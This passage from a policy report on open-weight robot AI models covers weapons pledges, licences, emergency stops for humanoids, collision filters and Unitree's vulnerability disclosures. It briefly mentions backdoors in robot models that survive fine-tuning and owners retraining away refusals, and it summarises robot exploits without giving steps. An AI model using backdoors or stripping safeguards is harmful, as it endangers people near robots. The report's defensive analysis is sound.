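Developers might be able to make refusals harder to remove. The backdoors that Zhou and colleagues put into VLAs mostly survived ordinary fine-tuning, so some trained behaviour can persist. But the users in that scenario didn't know there was a backdoor to remove. An owner who wants to remove a refusal can test whether it is still there and keep training until it is gone.

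Today's open VLAs probably don't refuse much. A VLA that outputs only movements can't refuse in words, so the most it can do is keep the robot still or move it away. VLAs also learn mainly from recordings of robots carrying out instructions, which contain few examples of declining one. The vision-language model a VLA was built from may have learned to refuse requests in words, but the VLA may still carry them out.

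Researchers have not firmly established how often the main open VLAs refuse harmful instructions. The backdoor and misleading-image studies counted completed and failed tasks, not refusals. A robot may fail to carry out a harmful instruction because it is clumsy, so a fair test of refusal would have to show that it can make the same movement when the instruction is harmless.

To refuse the right instructions, a model would also have to judge the scene, since the same downward push of a knife can slice a carrot or injure a hand. A model that refused every instruction involving a knife would be useless in a kitchen, while one that checked only for threatening words would miss harmful instructions phrased in ordinary language.

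Some robots use a separate language model to interpret requests and plan actions, and that model can refuse in words. Keeping its weights private doesn't guarantee that it will refuse. The robot in the Black Hat test used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, which Google hosts without releasing the weights. However, Google can change a hosted model for all its users at once.

If a VLA doesn't refuse harmful instructions, publishing its weights can't remove that safeguard. The company does give up the control it would have over a hosted service, but this matters only if it would have screened instructions or closed accounts.

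### The 2022 pledge against arming robots

In October 2022 the robotics companies Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against misuse, which Crowe reprints in full. They pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software they develop for advanced robots, and not to support others who do. They also promised to look into technical features that could reduce the risk, and to review customers' intended uses "when possible".

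The companies added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law. It is unclear whether this exemption covers military use of their robots. A rifle on a newly adapted robot dog is hard to describe as an existing technology, but an army could argue that it is using the robot for defence, as the exemption allows.

The pledge also covers only weapons. One of the two robots in the Cambodia exercise could send reconnaissance video to command posts, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Selling a robot for that job would not clearly break the pledge, even though the video could help soldiers choose a target.

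The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, not their customers or competitors. Boston Dynamics also prohibits firearms on its robots in its terms of service, according to NewsX's *Chinese soldier walks robot dog amid rising Taiwan tensions*. Ghost Robotics, which was not one of the six signatories, has exhibited a robot dog with a long-range weapon. Staff at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which did not sign either, told Feng (2026) that it was developing a humanoid to load missiles onto aircraft (*Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications*).

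In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), Open Robotics said it had helped write the pledge letter because it was worried about armed mobile robots. According to Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized*, Open Robotics described the pledge as putting existing internal policies in writing. But ROS is open source, so an army can download it without asking. Open Robotics can decline to build or support a weapon, but it can't withdraw permission to use ROS, a difficulty that will be familiar to anyone publishing model weights.

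A manufacturer has its best chance of preventing misuse before a sale, when it can ask what the robot is for. According to Kharon, North University of China stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the pledge, that it was buying Unitree products for "weapon science and technology". Kharon's account does not establish whether Unitree saw those documents, but checking them is the kind of review the company had promised to do when possible.

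After selling a robot, the manufacturer could monitor its use only by collecting data from it, which auditors criticised Unitree for doing with the G1. Data such as joint positions and battery levels wouldn't necessarily reveal a rifle. Outsiders found the armed Unitree robots because armies and a college published pictures of them, which a private person who wanted to keep an armed robot secret would not do.

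Unitree issued denials when the pictures appeared. The letter appointed no one to hear complaints and set no penalty for breaking the promise. Even if Unitree had investigated honestly, its findings might have remained secret. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Kharon that rules China introduced in March 2025 made it illegal for the company to disclose details of the army's use of its robots.

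Governments put more visible pressure on Unitree than the other signatories did. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which examines US competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked three federal bodies to investigate Unitree's military role. The Pentagon briefly listed Unitree as an alleged Chinese military company in early 2026, according to Kharon. Kharon also notes that the prospectus for Unitree's share sale contained no reference to military uses.

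### Licences that allow any use

Open-source licences permit military use by design. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use. Brock told Hamill that the open-source community does not judge who uses its software or for what purpose, and leaves that to lawmakers.

ArduPilot uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run and alter the software. Its main conditions apply to people who pass copies on to others. Running ArduPilot on an armed drone does not breach the licence, so the military purpose of Ukraine's operation created no violation to detect or investigate.

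The code of conduct covers a much smaller group, the people who work on the project. ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI coding assistants, instructing them never to generate code that supports weaponization. This may keep such code out of the official project, but someone adapting a private copy can delete the instruction.

Hardware companies have more control than publishers of software or model weights because they can turn down an order. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* rules out selling its drone products for use in weapons or military robots. A buyer can lie or go through a reseller, but must still find someone willing to supply each unit. Once somebody has downloaded software or model weights, they can make unlimited copies without the publisher's help.

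### Model licences that restrict use

Publishers of model weights can let anyone download a model under a licence that, unlike an open-source one, forbids certain uses. Some restrictions protect a business, as the earlier limits on using GR00T in production did. Others are meant to prevent harm. OpenVLA, for example, is built on Meta's language model Llama 2 and is therefore subject to Llama's licence, which prohibits military and weapons-related uses.

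Such a licence is meant to bind everyone who uses the model, including people who fine-tune it, but it is hard to enforce. Someone may get the weights from an unofficial copy and say they never agreed to the terms, or live in a country where the publisher has no realistic chance of winning a case. The law in many places is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, which matters if the publisher has no contract with the user.

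The publisher also receives no information from a model that runs on someone else's computer, so it usually learns of a breach only if the user talks about it or someone else reports it. A restriction on military use is therefore more likely to catch people who publish their work, such as university researchers, than a secret weapons programme.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama language model for military purposes and described the work in a paper. Meta responded that any such use was unauthorised and violated its policy, but it had few ways to enforce the policy against people who already had the weights. Within days, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. A publisher of VLA weights for robots would have the same difficulty enforcing its terms. It would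 also have to decide whether to object to all military use or only to use by certain countries.

### What pledges and licence terms can still achieve

These rules can be worth having even if they wouldn't stop an army. Most people who build robots aren't trying to evade anyone, and they can learn from a clear rule what their colleagues will and won't accept. One participant in the ArduPilot forum thread described being selective about whom to help, having seen what related projects could lead to. A written policy makes it easier for an employee or volunteer to defend that kind of refusal, especially when the person asking is a paying customer.

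Refusing support can hinder misuse. Someone adapting a VLA to a new robot may need help with a bug, a private update or advice on collecting data, and the publisher can withhold all of these. A site that hosts models can also remove a fine-tuned version that its uploader advertises for hurting people. These measures slow down users who depend on the community, but they do little against a state agency with its own engineers or anyone whose downloaded copy already works well enough.

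Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. A ban on "military use" could cover a robot that searches for landmines or carries wounded soldiers. A university lawyer might reject a licence with vague terms even if nobody in the laboratory wants to build a weapon. A broad restriction can therefore deter careful users without affecting the most dangerous ones, who intend to ignore the licence.

For robot weights, a narrow ban on attaching weapons or deliberately injuring people would be easier to understand than a general ban on harmful or military use. A publisher that considers some military uses legitimate should say which ones. Publishers should also say who receives reports of a breach and what support they will withdraw, because the six robot companies' pledge specified neither.

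## Physical limits when the software cannot be trusted

Licences and refusals work only if the robot's owner cooperates, and passwords and encryption rely on code that may have flaws. A motor that can't turn quickly stays slow no matter who sends the commands. Engineers used physical limits to protect people from factory machines long before neural networks controlled any of them. Most of these methods also suit a robot arm that runs a VLA, but they work much less well on a robot that has to balance.

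### Where a limit has to sit

In the example of the robot arm and the cup, limits in the motor controllers restrict how fast the hand can move and how hard it can push, whatever the model outputs. A joint moves the hand at the joint's turning speed multiplied by its distance from the hand. If the shoulder can turn at no more than half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second, it can move a hand 0.8 metres away at no more than 0.4 metres per second, although the other joints can add to that. The force of a steady push is the motor's torque divided by the same distance, so a shoulder limited to 20 newton-metres can push with about 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag. The danger also depends on what the robot is holding, because a 25-newton push with a knife can cause a serious wound.

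Whether a limit survives an attack depends on which computer enforces it. If a speed limit is set in the client program or on the robot's main computer, an attacker with root access can raise it, delete the check, or send commands that bypass it. Laflamme listed turning off collision detection among the things an intruder could do to a G1. A limit inside the motor controllers is safer, but only if the main computer can't change it. On Brown University's Baxter, an outsider could alter the settings that keep the arm steady.

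Other protections can sit outside the robot's software. A safety computer is a separate controller that monitors a few sensors and orders a stop when one of them detects danger. It runs a short, fixed program and takes no instructions from the model. A stop button can be wired directly to the switches that supply power to the motors, so it doesn't depend on a network. A stop button in an app is only as reliable as its connection, and Sabouri reports that the control channel of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 accepted commands, presumably including the stop command, without checking who sent them. Distance also protects people without any electronics, because an arm bolted to a table can't hit someone beyond its reach unless it throws something.

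### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid dangerous

When a factory arm or a wheeled robot loses power, it brakes or coasts to a halt and stays there. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a standard emergency stop from Siemens, their employer, in which two switches called contactors cut the power. The pair is estimated to fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours of operation (1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour). Engineers can calculate this rate because the switches are simple and their failures are well documented.

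A walking humanoid that loses power falls over. To stop safely, it has to keep its motors running and balance, which requires working software, but an emergency stop is supposed to work regardless of the software. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". No comparable failure rate exists for a humanoid's balancing software.

Timing makes the problem harder. A two-legged robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but in the middle of a step it usually has to put its foot down first. Braking too hard can make it fall. Four-legged robots are steadier but have the same weakness when they move fast. Sabouri notes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds, which would hardly matter to a wheeled robot, can make a four-legged one miss its footing on stairs.

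### The energy of walking and of falling

The kinetic energy of a moving robot is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules, which Sabouri compares to dropping a 15-kilogram weight from 1.5 metres and considers enough to cause severe injury. Halving the speed to 1.5 metres per second cuts the energy by three quarters, to about 56 joules, so a speed limit is one of the most effective protections available.

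A fall releases energy even if the robot was standing still. The energy equals the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared) times the distance its centre of mass drops. For Unitree's G1, the table uses the mass of about 41 kilograms given earlier and an assumed drop of 0.5 metres, from 0.65 metres above the floor when the robot stands to 0.15 metres when it lies down.

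| Movement of a 41 kg humanoid | Energy |
|---|---|
| Walking at 0.5 m/s | 5 joules |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 21 joules |
| Moving at 2 m/s | 82 joules |
| Moving at 3 m/s | 185 joules |
| Falling from a standing position | 201 joules |

On these assumptions, cutting the power to a humanoid walking at 1 metre per second makes it fall, which releases about ten times the kinetic energy of its walk. This ratio does not depend on the robot's mass, because both energies are proportional to it. It does depend on the assumed drop, but a drop of 0.4 metres would still release about 160 joules. The floor and the robot's own joints would absorb much of this energy before it reached a person. The fall could still badly hurt a child beside the robot, though it would not endanger someone standing well clear.

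A robot could reduce the energy of a fall by getting lower first. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). But the robot needs working sensors and software to do this. In a laboratory, a more dependable method is to hang the humanoid in a harness from an overhead frame. The harness catches the robot if it collapses, so a wired button that cuts the power becomes safe to use again.

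### Stopping a humanoid while it keeps its balance

Ding and colleagues built a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres around a G1 EDU that picked up and put down small cubes. A conveyor closed off most of the area. They put a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, across the open side. A safety computer outside the robot received the curtain's signal and sent a stop command over a protected wireless link.

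The robot took 0.3 to 1 second to come to a standstill, much longer than any other stage. The researchers put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, apparently based on a normal wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. If the link took the full 192 milliseconds the system permits, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

These delays determine how far away people must be, so even a small robot can need a large room. The standard formula multiplies the stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, then adds a small allowance for reaching through the curtain. A stop of 1.1 seconds therefore requires at least 1.76 metres between the curtain and the danger, which is more than the shorter side of the work area. If the robot is walking toward the curtain at 1 metre per second, it needs another 1.1 metres plus its braking distance.

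The researchers also cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging because jamming the signal would only make the robot stop. But 12 trials can't establish a low failure rate, and the team left full tests of reliability and stopping distance for later.

The last component in this system is a program on the G1's own computer that receives the stop command and passes it to the balancing software. The study did not examine attacks, but an intruder with root access could presumably make that program ignore the command, and the robot would keep walking even though the light curtain and safety computer were working correctly.

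Researchers are also trying to predict when a humanoid can stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), co-written by three of the four Siemens researchers, proposes a monitor that predicts whether a robot would stay upright if someone pressed the stop button now. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping program and two predictors for the G1. If either predictor forecasts a fall, the robot stops balancing and its joints switch to a damping mode that resists movement.

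In simulation, the stopping program succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 metres per second and became much less reliable between 2 and 3. In a separate test on more familiar movements, the predictors wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed and rejected about a tenth of the stops that would have worked.

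On a real G1, the team tried five movements 30 times each, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment. The hardest movement failed 28 times, and the three easiest failed one to three times each. For the remaining movement, the paper reports 1 failure in 30 in one place and a 50% failure rate in another. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the predictors they were testing, which makes the real-robot results weaker evidence. Even in simulation, where 96.4% of stops succeeded, the robot fell about once in 28 stops. An intruder with root access could also disable the whole system.

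### Filters between the model and the motors

A safety filter checks each movement that a VLA proposes and changes it if it would cause a collision. Many recent filters use a control barrier function, a formula that turns the gap between the robot and an obstacle into a limit on how fast the robot may approach. If h is the gap, u the movement and α a function that rises with the gap, the filter solves:

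minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In words, it picks the permitted movement closest to the model's output. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets α to ten times the gap. The gripper may then approach at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 10 centimetres and 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre, and the limit falls to zero at contact.

Hu and colleagues tested this filter on π0.5 in SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles added. The mathematics guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has located and measured it correctly, but 31% of trials still ended in a collision. The filter sometimes chose the wrong obstacle or underestimated its size, and it did not protect the rest of the arm.

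In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used a filter that covered the whole arm and anything it was holding. It reduced collisions to 8.8% of trials, compared with 27% when they retested Hu and colleagues' filter. They also demonstrated their filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but did not report a failure rate. The setup needed two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, far more equipment than most owners of a low-cost arm have.

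Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested a filter with moving obstacles. It uses signals inside the VLA to identify the object the robot is reaching for and treats everything else as an obstacle. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, let the user name the objects to avoid, but they tested their filter on a purpose-built controller instead of a VLA.

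The table gives results from simulation. The studies used different tasks and counted collisions differently, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Filter | Trials with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 49–90% → 14–34%, depending on the group of tasks | from 20 points lower to 30 points higher |
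| Tabbara and colleagues, moving a block | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |

Filters often improved task success because a robot that knocks things over can block its own way. But success fell on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39%, partly because the VLA kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Tabbara and colleagues' filter did worst on table wiping, where the robot removed only 6% of the dirt, down from 62%, and still collided with something in 72% of trials.

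These experiments measured accidental collisions, not attacks. A filter that builds its own map of the room should also help against a backdoored model, since it would block a collision whatever caused the movement. That protection disappears if an intruder can feed the filter false camera images or has root access to the computer it runs on. With Park and colleagues' method, a tampered model might also give the filter the wrong target object. All of these filters have to let the robot touch something, so they can't prevent it from holding a knife when it shouldn't.

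Researchers don't often study physical safety and cybersecurity together. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards.

### Standards for robots that must balance

No published international safety standard yet covers industrial robots that fall over without power. According to the ISO proposal for a new one, the driverless truck standard excludes these robots, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not apply to industrial sites.

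The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, and had reached the committee stage by June 2026. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe. Adoption might eventually help manufacturers show that they comply with the EU Machinery Regulation.

The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out household and military robots, as well as any robot whose speed and direction a person fully controls. It would therefore cover a humanoid running a VLA in a factory but not the same machine in a home. A university laboratory might qualify if it keeps visitors out. ISO plans a second part on how to install such robots for particular jobs.

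China has moved faster, though mostly on performance. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026). A 41-kilogram robot walking at that speed has about 5 joules of kinetic energy, but the speed limit does not reduce the 201 joules of a fall. Other requirements cover performance, such as being able to walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground and succeeding in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm.

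### What a developer of weights can require

A company that publishes weights can't install a light curtain in someone else's laboratory or stop an owner from removing one, but it can state which physical limits its model needs in terms that a user can check. A warning such as "use with care" is too vague to check. For a tabletop arm, the instructions could give a maximum hand speed and require a wired stop button within the operator's reach. For a humanoid, they could specify a harness or a minimum distance from people, and report how long the robot took to stop in the developer's own tests.

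The instructions should also specify which computer must enforce each limit. A developer that tested its model with a safety filter should publish the collision rates with and without the filter, because a laboratory that leaves it out will run a more dangerous system than the one tested.

Some researchers will object that strict limits defeat the purpose of an open platform. Laboratories buy developer editions to control the motors directly. They cannot study running with a robot limited to 0.5 metres per second, and a 41-kilogram humanoid's legs need to exert about 400 newtons to hold up its body. Filters can also interfere with experiments. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle sometimes left the arm in a position that was rare in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA behaved erratically.

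This is a good argument against one permanent limit for every user, but a limit can depend on who is nearby. A robot can run at full speed behind a fence and slow down when someone opens the gate. A laboratory can also require a key switch, wired to the motor controllers, for the higher speed setting, so that a researcher in the room can turn it on but an intruder on the network can't. A wired stop button and an empty floor don't restrict the robot's movements.

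Physical limits are still a heavy burden on research that needs people close to a robot, such as teaching it to hand someone a cup or help them out of a chair. Those laboratories can't rely on distance, so they need low speeds, weak arms and a robot that won't fall on anyone. For now, a fixed arm or a wheeled base is often a better choice for such work than a humanoid. A key switch also won't stop an owner who intends harm, because the owner has the key.

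## How flaws are found, reported and repaired

A stop button limits the harm from a flaw but doesn't remove the flaw. Somebody still has to find it, persuade the right people to change the code, and get the change onto every affected robot. Unitree handled this badly in mid-2025 and considerably better a few months later. A company that publishes VLA weights could copy much of what Unitree learned about answering reports, but much less of how it repairs robots.

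### Unitree's response before and after UniPwn

Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree about UniPwn on May 14, 2025. According to BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots*, the company created an email address for security reports only after two weeks of discussion, and showed little interest in the flaws. According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree indicated on July 20 that a fix might take years. The researchers published on September 20, 129 days after their first message. Unitree announced nine days later that most fixes were complete, but on October 7 AHA! confirmed that recent updates still did not fix the vulnerability.

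Accounts differ on when Unitree stopped answering. IEEE Spectrum puts it in July, while BeyondMachines puts it in early September, after the company announced a target value for its share sale. In the same correspondence, the researchers also pressed Unitree about its use of licensed code from MIT. Makris posted the robots' shared Bluetooth key on X in July, two months before the rest of the findings. Both must have made the conversation harder, but Unitree could repair the flaws without being on good terms with the researchers.

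The next case began on October 29, 2025, when Olivier Laflamme asked Unitree how to report a flaw that he and Ruikai Peng had found in a Go2, two days after the robot arrived. Unitree replied the next day and asked them to test newer firmware. Their first method didn't work on it, but within hours they found another way in, through programs that owners write in the Android app. Unitree reproduced both flaws by November 18 and opened a security response centre the next day. It sent out an update for the app flaw on February 24, 2026, 118 days after the first email.

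*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes Unitree's security team as prompt and respectful but stretched very thin. Coordinated disclosure protects robot owners only if the manufacturer also keeps the report confidential. In early November, however, someone passed the confidential technical report outside Unitree, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory shared it on X, apparently without realising that it was private. The post came down quickly.

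Laflamme's later report on the G1 EDU went more smoothly. He found in May 2026 that the ownership check was missing, and Unitree added it to its cloud service between July 1 and August 6. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) says Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1, five days after Laflamme published. The new version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

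| Flaw | First contact with Unitree | Repair | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | May 14, 2025 | None documented a year after publication | September 20, 2025 |
| Go2 programs altered in the app | October 29, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | February 26, 2026 |
| Firmware-update key | None before publication | None public | February 26, 2026 |
| G1 EDU, over Bluetooth | Around May 2026 | Cloud service by August 6, firmware on September 1, 2026 | August 27, 2026 |

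The case of the firmware-update key in the table shows how long a bad reputation can last. AHA! published that flaw without telling Unitree, citing "past hostility" to such reports, and owners of the robots got no warning. Unitree's response centre had been open for three months by then, and on the same day Laflamme published an account that described Unitree as cooperative.

Publishing UniPwn may have forced Unitree to improve. Laflamme thinks the company was trying to rebuild trust afterwards, and the dates fit. But Unitree was also preparing to sell shares, and US politicians were paying attention, which could also explain the improvement. Both of the good experiences are Laflamme's, and another researcher might have been treated differently.

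Rewards probably matter less to people who report flaws than getting a reply. Laflamme earned $6,700 for about three months of work on the G1, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., and the robot costs about $20,000. At those rates, people will mostly examine robots that they can already afford or that their employer owns. Expensive robots may therefore have few known flaws because few outsiders have examined them.

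### When open access really conflicts with authentication

The Go2's more serious flaw was a channel that accepted programs from anyone on the local network. Unitree appears to have closed it only on the standard robot. Laflamme expected it to stay open on the EDU edition because of that edition's purpose, though he added that this could change. Closing the channel would take away the access that EDU buyers paid for.

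This is a good reason to keep the channel, but not to let strangers use it. A researcher who has to present a key can still command every joint. The missing authentication therefore gives the owner no extra capability, but it lets everyone else on the Wi-Fi control the robot too.

Requiring authentication does make robots harder to use in a few situations. Existing laboratory code may send commands without credentials, so an update that suddenly required them would stop every customer's programs from working. A robot that thirty students share needs a way to add and remove users, and losing a key must not lock the laboratory out of the robot. A manufacturer can solve most of these problems with a transition period and a reset button on the robot's body.

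A harder conflict arises when the manufacturer holds the keys, because authentication can then close a platform that could stay open under the owner's control. If Unitree issued every credential through its cloud, an owner's access would last only as long as the company and its servers. AHA! suggests that robots should accept only firmware updates with a valid digital signature. This would block versions altered by a stranger, but also those modified by the owner, unless the owner could add a second trusted key.

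Owners who have no official way to get root access sometimes rely on flaws instead. Laflamme and Peng used older firmware and the UniPwn flaws to get into their own Go2 and study it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", for instance to turn off its Bluetooth. This gives some of the most careful owners a reason to avoid security updates. A documented way for owners to get root access would remove that reason.

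### What a reporting policy settles in advance

UniPwn's researchers spent part of their first two weeks finding out where to send a report. A disclosure policy provides that information in advance. The ROS 2 Security Working Group wrote one for the project. *ROS 2 Security Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which announced it, describes the policy as covering how to report a flaw and what to expect afterwards. The policy applies to the ROS 2 Common Packages. Most of the ready-made packages that Shen and colleagues counted came from other suppliers, so anyone who finds a flaw in one of those would presumably have to track down its author.

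Policies often set a 90-day deadline, but they count it from different points. Alias Robotics tells the maker immediately and publishes after 90 days, or sooner if a fix comes out. UBTECH, another Chinese maker of humanoids, aims in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to release a patch within 90 days of confirming the flaw. Under Alias Robotics' rule, the UniPwn researchers could have published on August 12, 2025, more than five weeks earlier than they did. Under a rule like UBTECH's, the 90 days would not have started until Unitree confirmed the problem. Counted from confirmation, Unitree took 98 days to repair the Go2 app flaw, eight days longer than UBTECH's target.

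In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, AgiBot commits to publishing an advisory when it releases a fix and, where appropriate, requesting a CVE, so owners can look up whether their robot is affected. Boston Dynamics promises a timely investigation in *Vulnerability Reporting*, without specifying a number of days, and asks researchers not to disrupt products they don't own.

A written policy doesn't guarantee that a company will act on vulnerability reports, but the lack of one can be a sign that it won't. When researchers contacted Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, the company replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports or outside security research. Version 5.5.0 of the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 has three serious flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. quotes the Spanish cybersecurity agency's advisory that no solution had been reported, which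 leaves open whether Ghost Robotics is working on one.

Getting a CVE, the catalogue number assigned to a flaw, can cause further delay. Laflamme tried to reserve CVEs for the Go2 flaws on January 5, 2026 through an organisation authorised to assign them. He turned to VulnCheck on February 20 and received two within hours. The automated tools that companies use to check their equipment may never flag a flaw that has no CVE, even if the researcher's blog describes it in full.

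### What the databases count

Alias Robotics set up the Robot Vulnerability Database to collect robot flaws in one place. Its paper *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* lists more than 280 entries at launch, 236 of them weaknesses in ROS 2. A weakness is a mistake that might be exploitable, whereas a vulnerability is one that an attacker could actually use. The share for ROS 2 is weak evidence of how its security compares with that of commercial robots, because the count depends on where people looked for flaws. Anyone can scan open-source code automatically, while someone has to buy a closed robot and take it apart to examine it.

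The database accepts contributions from anyone, and European Union research funding supported some of the work. The project was still active in 2026, since OpenTrain lists an update to its files on May 28. However, the company seems to have slowed down in assigning CVEs. Around mid-2026, GCVE listed no new records from it in the previous 180 days.

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a larger database. It covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these figures, from data up to November 16:

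| Records | Finding | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed records | An attacker can work over a network or from nearby | 897 (79.1%) |
| All 1,134 assessed records | An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 |
| 255 robot records | An attacker needs a network connection but no login or action by the user | 167 (65.5%) |
| 255 robot records | Evidence confirms a fix | 127 (49.8%) |
| 255 robot records | The group thinks serious physical effects are possible | 81 (31.8%) |

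For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%. The Unitree cases suggest that much of the gap of 40 percentage points is real. But the figures count only repairs for which there is evidence, and that evidence is easier to find for AI software than for robots. When developers repair an open-source AI library, they usually change code that anyone can inspect. A robot maker can repair firmware without announcing which version contains the fix, and outsiders may not own the robot to test it. Firmware 1.5.5.0 for the G1 EDU might not count as a confirmed repair even if it works.

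Records can also contradict themselves. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a critical flaw in five versions of Go2 firmware and leaves the field for a fixed version empty. The same page includes a recommendation, which OffSeq labels as AI-suggested, to install a later version because it contains the official fix. An owner would have to ask Unitree whether a fix exists, and someone compiling statistics would have to decide which part of the record to believe.

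Modern Robotics & A.I. does not explain how the group chose its records, except that they are public. Researchers favour cheap robots and flaws they can reach wirelessly, so the 255 records are not a random sample of robot flaws, and the percentages describe only published ones. The database's makers stress that their judgements about physical harm do not mean anyone has carried out such attacks. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and its researchers also organise the Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime. VicOne has an interest in demand for robot security, though others can easily check the basic counts if they can download the records.

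### AI tools make flaws easier to find

Finding a flaw in a robot used to require knowledge of its messaging, its electronics and its motors. In a study from March 2026, Alias Robotics and a researcher from IOActive tested how much of that work an AI agent could do. They gave the agent a consumer robot's name and access to the robot, but no documentation. People guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service.

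IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports 38 flaws in a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and rates 30 of them critical or high in severity. In 2017, IOActive's researchers found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots. The new study found an average of about 13 flaws per product, compared with no more than four in the old one, but the products were too different for this to measure how much AI helped the researchers.

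The study gives only limited support to IOActive's claim that attackers no longer need specialist knowledge. One of its researchers has been hacking robots for about a decade, and IOActive describes no test comparing how beginners did with and without the tool. Many of the flaws were basic, such as products that required no password. Both companies also sell robot security tools or services.

Still, the general trend is hard to doubt, because it also appears well outside robotics. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run code remotely. A capable general-purpose model can explain an unfamiliar protocol to anyone, so an attacker may need less patience and training than the people who studied the Go1 needed.

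Defenders can also use AI models to find flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported on December 2 that its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when given the code without hints. The models also found new flaws, including one in an open-source security chip design, which its developers have since patched. A publisher of robot weights could run a similar check on its example server and client before releasing them. The check would cost little compared with training the model, and it could plausibly catch an ordinary coding mistake like the one in LeRobot's server.

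Tools that find flaws faster help owners only if somebody repairs those flaws. GitHub split its bug bounty programme into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). GitHub is a large software company with experienced security staff, whereas a robot maker whose small team already struggles to answer its email could easily lose a serious report among dozens of worthless ones. Attackers don't have to sort through these reports, so for a while the extra discoveries may help them more than owners.

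### Why weights are harder to repair than firmware

How quickly a repair protects people depends largely on where the faulty part runs. A researcher reported a flaw in Shark robot vacuums in March 2026. It was still open on July 17, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026), and the researcher recorded it as fixed on July 20. The manufacturer had corrected its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. Repairing firmware takes more effort than repairing a cloud service, and repairing model weights takes even more.

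| Faulty part | What the publisher or maker does | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Changes its own server | Nothing |
| Robot firmware | Releases a new version for each affected model | Install it, or allow automatic updates |
| Open-source model server | Releases corrected code | Update and restart the server, keeping the same weights |
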